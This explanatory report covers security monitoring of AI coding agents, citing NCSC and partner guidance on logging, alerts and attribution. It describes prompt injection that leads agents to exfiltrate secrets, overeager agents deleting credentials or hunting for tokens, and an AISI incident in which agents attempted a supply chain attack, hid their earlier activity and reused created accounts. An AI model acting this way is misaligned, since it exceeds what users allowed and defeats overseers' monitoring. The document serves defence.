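# Security alerts for AI coding agents: infrastructure changes, new network connections, vulnerable dependencies and authentication code

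## What coding agents do and what a security alert is

AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin carry out software tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling tools. A developer states a goal in ordinary language. The agent's language model picks an action, the surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Unlike earlier coding assistants, which suggested text for a developer to accept, an agent acts directly on the developer's machine and on whatever that machine can reach.

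A security alert is a notice sent to a person or system when an event (one recorded action) meets a rule. Security teams have long used alerts to watch staff accounts, servers and networks, and coding agents now produce many of the same events. Four kinds of event matter most: changes to infrastructure (the servers, networks, storage and cloud permissions that software runs on), connections to new network destinations, additions of vulnerable or malicious dependencies (third-party code a program needs), and changes to authentication and access-control code, which decides who may log in and what they may do.

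### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "add CSV export to the admin page". The page lists a company's customers, and the developer wants a button that downloads the list as a spreadsheet file.

| Step | What the agent ordinarily does | Which of the four kinds could occur |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Opens the admin page's source files, the README and the issue that describes the request | None yet, though text the agent reads can shape every later step |
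| Run a shell command | Runs the existing tests and starts the application locally | New network connection; infrastructure change, if the command calls the cloud provider |
| Install a package | Downloads a library that writes CSV files | New dependency; new network connection, if the package's install script contacts another server |
| Edit files | Adds the button and a web address that returns the file | Access-control change; infrastructure change; new dependency |
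| Open a pull request | Pushes the code to the company's code host and asks for review | New network connection, if the push goes to an unfamiliar host |
| Trigger deployment | Starts the automated process that puts the new code into service | Infrastructure change |

The agent may change infrastructure and access control even though the request mentions neither. A large export may time out in the browser, so the agent may write the file to cloud storage, which requires a new storage bucket and permission for the application to write to it. The agent can make that change through the cloud provider's management interface (the control plane) or by editing the files from which a tool builds servers, networks and permissions (infrastructure as code). The web address that returns the file also needs a check that the visitor is an administrator. The agent may reuse the existing check, leave it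 out, or loosen it because a test fails.

Reviewers often miss such changes. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, calls this the most common review failure with coding agents. The agent edits build configuration, unrelated tests or the lockfile (which records the exact version of every dependency), and a reviewer looking for the export button overlooks those edits. Some of these files, such as install scripts, Dockerfiles and GitHub workflows, run automatically with elevated privileges during build or deployment, so an edit made early in the task may not cause damage until the code ships.

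### Permissions, speed and approval prompts

An agent on a laptop usually has no account of its own and runs as the user, as Heaton (2026) writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*. The keys for deploying to production may be in the folders it reads. Gumbley and Ryan argue in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that because developers need elevated privileges, an attacker who takes over the assistant can move from the laptop into production systems. The UK Government, in its guidance on coding assistants, calls direct access to production an unacceptable risk.

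The agent also works faster than anyone can follow. Sysdig, a security company, recorded one session at the operating system level. In 10 seconds, the agent went through its loop five times, each time opening a shell, running one command and closing the shell. The developer saw only one reply, but the recording showed 64 process launches and several outbound connections. Cyber security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents can outpace human monitoring, so malicious behaviour may go unnoticed.

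Approval prompts pause the agent until a person clicks yes or no, but many developers switch them off or stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) describes similar habits found by the security company UpGuard, which examined more than 18,000 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories. About one in five allowed unrestricted file deletion, and nearly 20% let the agent save changes to the main code repository without review. Public repositories include many hobby projects, so corporate settings may be stricter.

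Anthropic also tested how well people read the prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and, partway through, swapped a clearly dangerous command into one prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it offers a product that replaces the prompts. But low stakes do not explain why the refusal rate also fell with practice, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Since August 2026 that check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, so for many developers an alert may now be the first sign anyone sees that something went wrong.

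### Three ways an agent comes to do harm

An agent can make a mistake, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or pursue its task beyond what its user permitted.

When agents make mistakes, they tend to misjudge what an action will affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that assumes a shared resource is a test copy. In the export task, the agent might test its query on a database that it thinks is local but that actually serves customers.

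In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. OWASP lists issue descriptions, review comments, READMEs, error messages, release notes and web pages among the places where instructions can be hidden. Anyone who can write to one of these can influence an agent that reads it, so an outsider could add a line to the CSV issue telling the agent to send the project's configuration file to an outside server. Heaton describes a test in which a single web page led an agent to send a file of production secrets to the researchers' server within 28 seconds, with nothing on screen to show it.

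How often injection works depends on the model and its safeguards. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, each model faced 720 attempts. None succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's comparable review mode and 19.03% with that model in Full Access mode. The attacks originally targeted an older Claude model. A real attacker can tune an attack to a specific agent, so a success rate of zero in this test is weaker evidence of protection than it appears.

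The third source of harm is an agent doing more than it was authorised to do, which can happen without an attacker and even when the agent understands the goal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changes something or reads from a sensitive location such as the folder of SSH keys. In their example, when asked to tidy up a folder, a cautious agent removes two junk files and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production credentials.

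Qu and colleagues built 500 harmless tasks with traps of this sort and ran four agents on them about 7,500 times in total. The agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. The agent software mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with its permission gate disabled. On a smaller set of paired tasks, deleting the passage that spelled out what the user allowed raised one model's rate in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, reports an overall rate of 19.51% on harmless tasks. These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday work, because both benchmarks select tasks that tempt them to. Newer models have also replaced the ones Qu and colleagues tested.

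Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, but says it does not currently see this in practice. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, divides the problem into accidents and injection, and worries more about injection.

The division hardly matters for an alert. Suppose the agent sends customer records to a server the company has never contacted. The connection looks the same in the log whether the agent confused two addresses, obeyed a hidden line in the issue, or decided an online converter was the quickest way to check its CSV output. A rule that fires on unfamiliar destinations does not depend on the reason, and whoever receives the alert can cut the connection first and look for the cause afterwards. At AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and staff learned what the agent had done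 only when they later reviewed its activity.

Anthropic designed its automated check on the same principle. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the content the agent has fetched, which is where hostile text enters. When Anthropic added both back, the check did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

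The action alone cannot show whether the user wanted it, though. Anthropic also tried a version that was given only the commands, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Even the version that was given the user's messages let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. Alerts have the same limit, because a rule can detect that the agent changed the administrator check, but somebody still has to compare the change with the request.

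### From event to alert

An event, in one definition from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is any observable occurrence involving computing assets. For coding agents, it is useful to treat each recorded action as one event, such as running a command, changing a file or opening a connection. NIST defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks, normally with the time of each. Nearly all of these events are routine. An event is security-critical if it can expose data, widen access or damage a running service, either by itself or as one of several steps.

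A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs from laptops, cloud accounts and code hosts in one place and runs alert rules over them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how a SIEM converts logs to a common format, since one source may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress". It then compares the events with a baseline of normal activity and a set of rules, and issues an alert when an event departs from the baseline or matches a rule. If a machine sends no logs, the SIEM has a blind spot there, whatever its rules.

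The alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes that a SOC is often separate from the staff who run the services, so that those staff are not the only ones checking their systems. In the export task, an analyst might see that a developer's laptop contacted an unknown address at 14:02, find that an agent session was open at the time, and ask the developer whether the task required the connection.

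An organisation can record an agent's action, alert someone to it, require approval for it or block it. If an agent wants to install a CSV library that nobody at the company has used before, recording logs the installation, but perhaps no one reads the entry until an investigation months later. An alert also lets the installation go ahead, but notifies someone. An approval request pauses the agent until a person answers, and a block refuses the installation, so the agent must find another way or give up. Recording and alerting take none of the developer's time, but they come too late to stop the installation. Approval requests and blocks can stop it, but they interrupt legitimate work whenever the rule behind them is wrong. These methods can also be combined. For example, Claude Code's check blocks single actions and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

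### Why these four kinds of event

Infrastructure changes, new connections, bad dependencies and changes to access-control code come first because each can cause harm that is hard to undo, widen later access or let data leak. Deleting a production database may destroy the only copy. A loosened administrator check or an overly broad cloud role stays in place after the session ends, and anyone who finds it can use it. Customer records can't be taken back once they have reached an outside server. A malicious package can do all of these things, since its code may run with the agent's permissions during installation and again wherever the finished product runs. Practitioners focus on much the same areas. Gumbley and Ryan recommend logging an agent's file changes, network calls and dependency changes, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns of unexpected dependencies and of agents that modify infrastructure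 through connected tools. These events also come first because they usually leave traces outside the agent, in cloud records, network logs, lockfiles and version control, so an alert need not rely on the agent's account of what it did.

The four kinds of alert miss many risky actions, the most serious of which is reading secrets. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. None of the four alerts would fire until the agent used a token or sent one somewhere new. The alerts also miss deleted files or code branches, the removal of inconvenient tests, and edits to instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which steer an agent's later sessions and which OWASP treats as security-critical. An agent can also send data to a site that developers already use. When one of Anthropic's own agents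 failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Developers' machines may well connect to such a site every day, in which case a rule that looks for new destinations would not have raised an alert.

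## What the NCSC and its partners advise on logging and monitoring

The NCSC's general guidance on logs and alerts covers any IT system and predates the spread of coding agents. In 2026 the NCSC added advice on AI agents, part of which it wrote with the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. None of this guidance provides ready-made alert rules for coding agents, so an organisation has to work them out by applying the advice to what its agents can do.

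### General advice on logs and alerts

The "Logging and monitoring" chapter of the NCSC's *10 Steps to Cyber Security* distinguishes logging from monitoring. Logging lets investigators work out later what happened. Monitoring means analysing the logs for signs of known attacks or unusual behaviour, so that someone can respond in time to limit the damage. The NCSC says needs vary by organisation. Some may only need to collect logs in case of an incident, while others are attacked so often that they need a security operations centre (SOC). Letting agents work with a developer's permissions is a reason to move towards a SOC, because an agent can do damage long before anyone opens a log.

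Another NCSC guide, *Introduction to logging for security purposes*, sets out what logs are for. communitiesuk's *Guidance for logging*, from the UK's housing and local government ministry, lists the five questions that the NCSC wants an organisation to be able to answer after an incident:

- What took place?
- How much harm did it do?
- Which steps should come next?
- Did the repairs made after the incident work?
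- Are the organisation's defences doing their job?

*Logging*, from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, lists the same five questions and adds that even partial answers speed up recovery. The US agency CISA applies a similar test in its guidance for federal agencies. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes that test as whether an agency can use its logs when an attack happens.

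A single log can answer only some of the five questions. Suppose an alert shows that the agent building the CSV export has sent a file to an unfamiliar server. The network log records the time, the address and perhaps the size of the transfer. To judge the impact, the analyst also needs a record of commands and file reads, because the network log doesn't show which file the agent sent or whether it held real customers' records. The next step depends on whether the file contained passwords or keys, which someone would have to replace. After the team blocks the address, the network log shows whether any machine is still trying to reach it.

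The NCSC may have revised the guide in 2026, but the evidence is poor. Cyber Tzar's aggregator entry, *Introduction to logging for security purposes* (2026), gives a publication date of 23 June 2026 but also shows that the aggregator received the item in October 2024. The date in the feed may have changed without any revision to the text.

In the *10 Steps* chapter, the NCSC recommends storing the most important logs for at least six months, because months can pass before anyone detects an incident. Keeping logs this long is important for tracing malicious dependencies. If researchers discover in June that a package was malicious, a company whose agent installed it in February needs the February logs to find out which machines ran it.

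The NCSC also advises organisations to protect logs from tampering and to detect when they stop arriving. It suggests an automatic alert for when messages stop or a regular test event fails to arrive. On developers' laptops, a simple version would go off whenever a laptop was closed. An alert that compared two sources would work better, for instance one that goes off when the code host receives a push from a laptop that has sent no logs all day.

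The NCSC advises organisations to base alerts on the threats they expect, so that the alerts are relevant and somebody can act on them. It also recommends writing policies that define appropriate use of a system and then monitoring whether people follow them. communitiesuk also advises organisations to choose their logs based on the threat, which determines which systems to record and in what detail. Its list of devices starts with Windows and Linux servers, followed by databases, email servers, firewalls, remote-access devices and network switches.

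That list would suit an office network, but it would work poorly for a team that uses coding agents because it omits the code host and the cloud control plane. Firewalls record new connections, but the other three kinds of event are mostly recorded in those two places. The NCSC does name cloud services, along with networks and devices, as places to consider monitoring. A team that took its log sources from an older checklist could follow the advice and still have no record of an agent opening a storage bucket to the public.

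An agent's events are also hard to judge because they look ordinary. In 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) worked with the NCSC and other agencies on a baseline for event logging, which includes a section on detecting "living off the land". In this technique an attacker uses the tools already on a machine instead of bringing in malware. A hijacked coding agent does much the same, since it works through the shell, the package manager and the cloud provider's command-line program. A rule that flags unfamiliar programs will therefore miss it, so the alert has to depend on what the familiar program did.

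### Principle C1 of the Cyber Assessment Framework

Security monitoring is mandatory for some organisations. It is principle C1 of the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which is used to judge the security of organisations that run essential functions. Its purposes, according to Government Security Group's *C1 Security Monitoring*, are to detect potential security problems and to track whether protective measures still work. UK government departments must meet C1 at the level set for them. Other organisations must follow the framework only if legislation or some other lawful authority requires it, according to *National Cyber Security Centre - Cyber Assessment Framework*, a guide by the software vendor LogRhythm. The guide dates version 4.0 of the framework to August 2025, nine months after the Government Security Group last updated its page.

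C1 requires monitoring to change along with an organisation's technology and the threats it faces, so a department that adopts coding agents should revisit its alerts. The Government Security Group also advises keeping communication between components simple, because departures from the design are then easier to notice. An agent that should contact only its model provider, the code host and one package registry is easier to monitor than one allowed to connect anywhere on the internet, because any fourth destination is unexpected.

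The same guidance recommends comparing logs with indicators of compromise, which are addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that investigators have linked to known attacks. This would catch an agent that installs a package already reported as malicious, but not one that uploads customer records to a legitimate file-conversion site, because nobody has reported that site as malicious.

### The 2026 advice on agents

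Three publications deal directly with AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The NCSC summarised it in a blog post on 15 May, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI*. On 20 August, the NCSC published "Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI", interim advice based on its own research.

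The August advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* links the advice to a government-backed safety assessment in July. Researchers identified 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply chain attack on an open-source project, which would reach victims through software they rely on. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

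The NCSC's August advice is provisional. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC is working with partners on formal guidance that will replace it. That guidance does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so an organisation that builds alerts on the August advice should expect to revise them.

This advice does not fit everyday coding agents well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A developer's agent that can read production keys is outside that limit, even when the task is as routine as a CSV export. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wrote its August advice mainly for organisations that build environments where agents act with considerable autonomy. Many companies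 have never built such an environment, because their developers installed an agent on their laptops. The controls still make sense for these companies, but they will need to put more in place before the advice on monitoring is much use.

### Monitoring what an agent does

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners asks operators to monitor everything an agent does, not only its inputs and outputs. It lists user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. It recommends comparing this activity with rules or a baseline of normal behaviour, and triggering an alert or a pause when something unusual appears. The May blog post, which New Business reprinted, says an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

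In August the NCSC gave more specific advice on what data to collect. Turner writes that organisations should be able to analyse an agent's activity both in near real time and afterwards. They should collect the agent's transcripts and traces, along with logs from its environment, such as access logs, proxy activity and network traffic.

A transcript shows what the developer asked for and which commands the agent issued, but it may not show what a script did after the agent started it. A proxy log can show that data left the machine, and the transcript can then help explain why. The joint guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against the system's logs, and a mechanism to flag differences between an agent's stated plan and its actions. If the agent reports that it tested the export locally but the proxy records a large upload, that mismatch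 alone justifies an alert.

An agent's stated reasons are useful for that comparison, but they are weak evidence that it did nothing wrong, so Anthropic withholds them from its automated check. A plausible explanation from the agent should not suppress an alert either.

Complete monitoring also produces a lot of text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that long chains of reasoning create very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, in which meaningful signals are hard to find. They recommend storage-efficient logging but do not say what to drop. The *10 Steps* chapter is more helpful because it lets the retention period vary with the cost, volume and usefulness of each source. A company could keep compact records of commands, connections and file changes for the full six months and delete the bulky transcripts sooner. But it would then lose the best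 evidence of what the developer had asked for, which often determines whether an action was legitimate.

Agents may also damage the logs. In one scenario in the joint guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The August advice goes a little further and calls for immutable logs where possible, meaning logs that nobody can alter once written. A coding agent that runs under its developer's account can usually change any file the developer can, so a log that exists only on the developer's laptop meets neither standard.

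Someone also has to be on duty to receive the alert. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. It wants security teams to handle agent activity much as they handle user activity, within their existing operations and incident response. For most companies, that means sending agent logs to the SIEM they already have.

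### Tracing an action to an agent and a person

An alert is much less useful if nobody can tell who or what caused it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and keeping a registry of approved agents. Any agent missing from the registry should get no access. The NCSC repeated the advice in August, asking that each agent's identity distinguish it from human users and other systems. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that when something odd happens at 2am, the company can then tell which agent did it and switch off only that one.

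Coding agents on a laptop usually use the developer's account. If an agent creates a storage bucket, the cloud log records that the developer created it, and an analyst has to work out which of them did.

An agent's separate identity does not show whose instructions it was following. The joint guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. A coding agent that obeys instructions hidden in an issue would leave similar logs. An analyst can use the agent's identity to decide where to look, but an alert rule that exempts trusted agents would miss the attack.

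The agencies warn that when agents start other agents, operators cannot always see the chain of delegation. They recommend a unified audit log of the exchanges between agents. Without one, an analyst may find the sub-agent that installed a package but not the request that led to the installation.

The August advice adds a form of attribution that the joint guidance lacks. Turner reports that the NCSC wants outsiders to be able to identify autonomous activity too, for example by looking up who owns an IP address or reading identifying information that the agent adds to its messages. If a company's agent starts probing someone else's server, the server's owner may well notice before the company does. With this information, the owner can contact the company, which can then act on the report much as it would on its own alert.

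### Who answers for the agent and who can stop it

The May blog post gives the clearest advice on responsibility. According to the text in New Business, before an organisation connects an agent to real systems or data, it should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC adds that the people responsible need both the power and the incentive to intervene. An analyst who fears blame for interrupting a release may leave a suspicious session running, even with the authority to stop it.

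These roles can easily fall to different people. In the export task, the developer owns the session, a platform team approves access to the cloud account, and the SOC monitors both. If the SOC can see an alert but only the developer can end the session, the SOC has to reach the developer before the session can be stopped.

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that policies define legal accountability and risk ownership, and that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend live monitoring with the ability to interrupt a task, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Under the more demanding August advice, organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Turner notes that this may mean cutting off its network access and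 its link to the model as well as stopping the process.

### How far the advice supports the four alerts

The NCSC's advice supports alerting on infrastructure changes, new connections, risky dependencies and access-control changes, each to a different degree. Neither the joint guidance nor the *10 Steps* chapter groups the four into a single list of things to alert on, and press accounts of the August advice mention no such list, so the grouping should not be credited to the NCSC.

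| Kind of event | Advice that supports an alert | Where the advice is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure changes | Australian Signals Directorate: human approval for high-impact actions such as system resets and deleting critical records; logs of identity and privilege changes. NCSC: monitoring of cloud services | Edits to infrastructure as code; which control-plane changes deserve an alert |
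| New network connections | Australian Signals Directorate: human approval for network egress where errors are costly. Turner: collection of proxy and network logs; refusal of connections by default. Government Security Group: detection of communication outside the design | When a destination counts as new |
| Vulnerable or malicious dependencies | Australian Signals Directorate: a warning about agents that load new packages; verification and a registry of third-party components. New Business: management of supply chain risk | An alert when an agent adds a package or changes a lockfile |
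| Changes to authentication and access-control code | Australian Signals Directorate: logs of identity and privilege changes; a ban on agents changing their own privileges | An agent editing the code itself |

Of the four kinds of alert, those for new network connections have the most direct support in the guidance. The agencies recommend human approval for egress, but this would be hard to apply to every connection a coding agent makes because developers soon stop reading frequent prompts. The August advice is more workable. It recommends that organisations allow the destinations a task needs and, where an allowlist gives too little control, use a proxy that requires manual approval for traffic outside the agreed boundaries.

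Much of the advice on dependencies concerns the agent's own components rather than the packages it adds to a company's product. When the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend verifying third-party components, they mean parts of the agent system, such as a plug-in that lets the agent search the web. A company could follow that recommendation fully without checking the CSV library that the agent adds to its product, though the reasons for checking it are just as good.

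The infrastructure advice misses deletions that happen after the agent has acted. Requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records works if the agent issues the command itself. But an agent can also edit an infrastructure-as-code file to remove the lines that describe a database. At deployment, an automated process reads the file and deletes the database under its own account rather than the agent's. An approval rule that checks only the agent's commands would treat the change as a routine edit to a text file.

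The advice on access control has a larger gap. Logs of privilege changes record when a person or an agent gains a role. If the agent removes the administrator check from the web address that returns the export, any customer who finds the address can download the full customer list. Those logs don't record the change, because nobody's role has changed.

An organisation can fill this gap by following the NCSC's general method. The *10 Steps* chapter recommends setting a policy and monitoring whether people keep to it, and the August advice is to write down the red lines an agent must not cross. A company could decide that no agent may change login or permission code without a security review, list the files containing such code, and raise an alert whenever an agent's commit changes one of them. The NCSC has not published this rule, but the rule follows from the advice to build alerts around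 expected threats.

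## Recording an agent's actions and telling them apart from a person's

One command from a coding agent can leave entries in as many as five logs. The agent's software keeps a session log, the operating system can record every program that starts, and a network proxy (a server that relays outgoing traffic) records where connections go. The code host and the cloud provider keep their own audit logs. To combine these logs, an analyst needs to know which entries belong to the same agent session.

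### Five places where an action leaves a record

In the table below, the Claude Code delay comes from Anthropic's *Monitoring*, and the delay for CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud control-plane log, comes from AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. The other delays depend on how a company sets up its tools.

| Log | What it captures | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session log and hooks | Prompts, tool calls, and whether a person or a setting approved each call | What a script did after the agent started it | 5 seconds by default for Claude Code events |
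| Operating system process records | Every program that starts, including programs that a script starts | The reason for starting it | Usually seconds |
| Network proxy log | Time, destination and size of each connection | Traffic that avoids the proxy; the content of encrypted traffic, unless the proxy decrypts it | Usually seconds |
| Source-control audit log | Actions on the code host, such as opening a pull request | Work that is still on the laptop | No entry until the work reaches the code host |
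| Cloud control-plane log | Creation, change and deletion of cloud resources | Reads of stored files, unless the company turns on that logging | About 5 minutes on average for CloudTrail, with no guarantee |

Hooks are small programs that the agent's software runs before or after a tool call. Claude Code gives each hook the same call number that it writes in the session log, so a company can match the hook's record of a call to the log entry.

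Claude Code exports its session log only if a company turns the export on. According to Anthropic, the default export records which tool the agent used, how long the call took and whether it succeeded, but omits the command and the developer's prompt. An analyst could learn that the agent ran a shell command at 10:41 but not that the command created a storage bucket. Administrators can include the commands and prompts through separate settings. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), Copilot agents can send prompts, responses and tool calls directly to a SIEM, but only business customers with centrally managed accounts can turn this on.

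Process records list each program that a script started, such as one that contacts another server while a CSV library installs, but they can't show whether the developer wanted those programs to run.

Alerts on new destinations rely on proxy logs, which don't depend on the agent's own software. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), traffic through the anonymity network Tor set off the first alert on 28 July 2026, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch that evaluation as it ran. Without such monitoring, even a log that arrives within seconds may not produce a quick alert.

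GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a view of the last 180 days of agent activity in the audit log. The log doesn't include prompts that a developer sends to Copilot locally, as Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* points out.

AWS says CloudTrail records calls from any client, so an agent can't avoid the log by switching from the command line to a script. But by default it logs only management events, such as creating a bucket, and not data events, such as reading a file in one. A company could see its agent create a public bucket for the CSV export and have no record of a stranger downloading the customer list from it. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* says that entries appear in no specific order. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains that a single request can produce several entries, because AWS services make further calls on the user's behalf. Alerts on infrastructure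 changes have to allow for this, or they will count one request several times.

### Attribution step by step

To connect an entry in any of these logs to an agent and a person, a company needs to do four things:

1. Give each agent its own identity, so that the logs name the agent instead of the developer.
2. Issue credentials that expire soon after the session ends. At AISI, one agent left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.
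3. Attach a session number to everything the agent does, in a form that each log will keep.
4. Record the name of the person responsible for the session, who is normally the developer who started it.

GitHub records much of this for its own cloud agent. Its audit log has one field showing that the actor is an agent, another with the session number, and a third with the person who started the action. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that Copilot appears as the author of each commit (a saved set of code changes) and the person who assigned the task appears as co-author. The commit message links to the session log.

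The session number is the hardest part because each product has its own. Claude Code, for instance, puts a session number on its events but assigns a new one whenever the developer clears the conversation. A company can solve this by starting every agent through a small launcher program that generates a number. The launcher can add the number to Claude Code's events as a custom label and use it as the agent's login name on the proxy. When the launcher requests temporary AWS credentials, it can also use the number as the session name, which CloudTrail records with each call. Programs that the agent starts can inherit the number as an environment variable, though not every process recorder saves environment variables.

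If a log identifies the agent but no person, an analyst can tell that an agent acted but doesn't know whom to ask about it. This happens with Claude Tag, a product that lets people call on Claude in a shared team channel. Claude works there under the organisation's shared identity, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who made the request.

Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, asks whether a company has tied each machine identity to one system, purpose, owner and period of authorisation. It also asks whether the company records when someone reuses or revokes an account. The authorisation period is useful for alerts because any activity outside it is suspicious, whatever the agent was doing.

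### One action in four logs

Suppose the agent working on the CSV export creates a storage bucket, and the company has taken all four steps. The logs might contain these entries, simplified and with invented details:

```
10:41:07 agent    session=4417 owner=t.hall command="aws s3 mb s3://acme-exports"
10:41:07 process  session=4417 parent=claude program=aws host=laptop-31
10:41:08 proxy    session=4417 destination=s3.eu-west-2.amazonaws.com sent=1.2KB
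10:41:08 cloud    session=4417 identity=coding-agent action=CreateBucket result=success
```

An analyst can collect the four lines in one search for the number 4417. The agent's log shows the command and the person responsible, and the process record confirms that the program ran. The proxy log shows that the laptop sent too little data to contain a long customer list, and the cloud log confirms that the bucket exists. The lines arrive at different times even though their timestamps are close together. An analyst who looks at 10:43 may not find the cloud entry yet, and its absence doesn't mean that the command failed.

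If the agent uses the developer's account, the last line becomes:

```
10:41:08 cloud    identity=t.hall action=CreateBucket result=success
```

This is the usual arrangement on a laptop. An analyst can still try to match the cloud entry to the session log by time and command. That works if the developer was doing nothing else, but it becomes guesswork if they were typing cloud commands in another window or running two agents at once.

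The company also can't treat the agent differently from its developer. It can't write a cloud rule that applies only to agents, because no field distinguishes them from developers. If it revokes the credentials to stop the agent, it locks out the developer too.

When detailed logging is on, Claude Code records the identifier of each commit it makes successfully, so a company can trace the commit to a session even if it carries the developer's name. A commit that isn't in the session log may still contain the agent's work, because the developer may have committed the agent's edits by hand.

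### Marking AI-assisted changes

Some organisations ask developers to label AI-assisted code themselves. The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* (2026), a standard for engineers at the UK's interior ministry, requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes and make them visible and auditable through normal engineering records. It suggests adding "[AI-assisted]" to the commit message and a note to the pull request that the author has reviewed the generated code. A suitably qualified person must approve the change before it reaches production, and the team remains fully accountable for it.

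The rule works with any tool, including agents that run under a developer's account. But a typed label is weak evidence for an investigation, since a developer can forget it and an intruder can leave it out. "AI-assisted" also covers everything from one accepted suggestion to a change that an agent wrote and submitted alone. And a commit label can't cover the bucket in the example, which the agent created from the command line without changing any code. The Home Office standard requires traceability but not this particular label, so a team could also meet it by automatically linking commits to session logs, which would help an analyst more.

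### Keeping records where the agent can't change them

The agent at AISI that attempted the supply chain attack also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its proposed code, and it considered continuing under a new identity. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that a repository's history may be incomplete if the agent under investigation can change how its past activity appears. The firm advises companies to consider whether agents need write access to systems that may later supply evidence.

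On a laptop, an agent usually has that access. Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session in the developer's home folder, and Anthropic says that only the operating system's file permissions protect it. Those permissions don't stop an agent that runs as the developer, so an investigator should treat the transcript as a file the agent could have edited.

Exporting the log to another server solves most of this, if the agent can't redirect or stop the export. With Claude Code, an administrator can lock the destination through centrally managed settings, which override the developer's. The administrator also has to lock the setting that turns the export on, or a configuration file in a repository can turn it off. An attacker who can change that file could stop the logging before the agent runs its first command. Even with both settings locked, the export lags by a few seconds,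 so unsent events may be lost if the agent's process dies.

Cloud logs are safer by default. AWS keeps a 90-day history of management events, which it describes as immutable. An agent with broad cloud permissions might delete the company's own copy of the log, but the AWS history would remain.

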